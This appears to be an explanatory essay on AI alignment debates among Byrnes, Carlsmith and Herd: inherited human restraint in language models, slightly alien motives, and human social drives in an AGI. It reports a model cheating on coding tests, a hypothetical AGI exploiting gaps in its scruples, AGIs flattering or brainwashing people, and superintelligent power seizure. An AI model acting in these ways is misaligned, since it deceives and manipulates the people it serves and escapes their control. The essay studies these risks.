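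Language models may already have some human restraint without this machinery, because they learned to imitate the writing of people, most of whom wouldn't rob someone who asked them for help. Byrnes accepts that when a language model seems nice, that is some evidence that it is nice, because it inherited its behavior from people who mostly weren't pretending. Such a model acts as if c were above zero in the inequality for breaking a rule, though nobody knows whether it feels any displeasure.

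Carlsmith adds that pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before later training shapes its motives. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. He also objects that pessimists treat each case of bizarre behavior as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not treat the many cases of good behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy.

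This restraint is useful, but it may not last. Imitation can also pass on vices, as it apparently did when Anthropic's model learned to cheat on coding tests and began to act like a villain in other ways. Byrnes expects the influence of pretraining to weaken as developers add more reinforcement learning. Competition could also weaken restraint, even if some AGIs had good social drives, if companies replaced generous AGIs with more ruthless ones that earned more.

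A brain-like AGI as Byrnes defines it would not inherit restraint in this way. If developers instead added brain-like learning to a pretrained language model, the system might start out with human restraint, and its safety would depend on how long the restraint lasted.

### Whether safe motives have to be human

Carlsmith wrote his essay partly in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AIs alien drives and that a superintelligence acting on them would destroy everything people value. He agrees that this would be likely if an AI pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as possible. But he wants developers to instead build AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, and he thinks the motives of such AIs can be somewhat alien.

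Suppose training gives an AI a concept that Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every test but differs from it in some strange cases. The AI is dangerous only if the difference matters in a situation it actually encounters and where it could do serious harm. Two honest people may also disagree about an odd hypothetical lie, and we can still trust both of them. Carlsmith thinks that rejecting a power grab is more like recognizing a cat than like designing the most catlike image possible, which takes a more exact concept. Image classifiers sometimes fail on altered pictures that would fool no human, but they are still reliable enough for many uses.

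If he is right, developers may not need the complete model of human emotions that Byrnes lacks. But the argument is weaker for an AI that also searches for plans to achieve a goal. The vaccine AGI chose an option that its scruple happened not to cover. A planner with a strong goal would find the cases where schmonesty allows something dishonest, even if they were rare.

Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, which is why he would also limit what AIs can do. He focuses mainly on AIs of intermediate ability that could help people make later ones safe. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to stop smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power.

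Carlsmith and Byrnes disagree about whether developers could make an AGI want to be helpful. Byrnes argues that an AGI that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval would brainwash them. Carlsmith is encouraged by how well current models follow instructions in new situations. But those models learned from human text, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a brain-like AGI that didn't would behave.

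### Human drives outside human society

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, is more pessimistic about human drives. He co-wrote a 2017 paper that proposed reverse-engineering human social instincts, installing them in an AGI and then raising it in a loving family, but he no longer thinks this would be enough. He doubts that developers would manage to copy the instincts, and he thinks people with normal instincts behave well only within the particular societies they live in. Even there, many ordinary people have taken part in slavery and genocide. Some persuaded themselves that the victims weren't fully human or had started the conflict, and others went along because they feared for their families.

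An AGI would lack much of what restrains people. Its neighbors could not ridicule it, desert it or gang up on it as the !Kung did to a killer. Few of the norms it learned would cover abilities no person has ever had, such as making a thousand copies of itself.

Byrnes agrees that an AGI would fall outside the human range in its upbringing, and probably in its instincts and intelligence. Developers therefore could not argue that it was safe just because people with similar drives are. They would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce a person's morals, which nobody has written. He plans to look for parts of this theory in personality research, since he thinks people differ largely because the same drives are stronger in some than in others. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and good motives in people, and even if he did, he wouldn't trust it to hold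 far beyond the human range.

Byrnes still thinks human drives are worth copying. He argues that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, a sufficiently humanlike AGI should be too, and if they aren't, we are in trouble whatever anyone builds. This is a good reason to think a suitable mind could exist. But people have always had other people to stop them when they went wrong, and Byrnes expects a single superintelligence to end up with far more power than anyone who might object.
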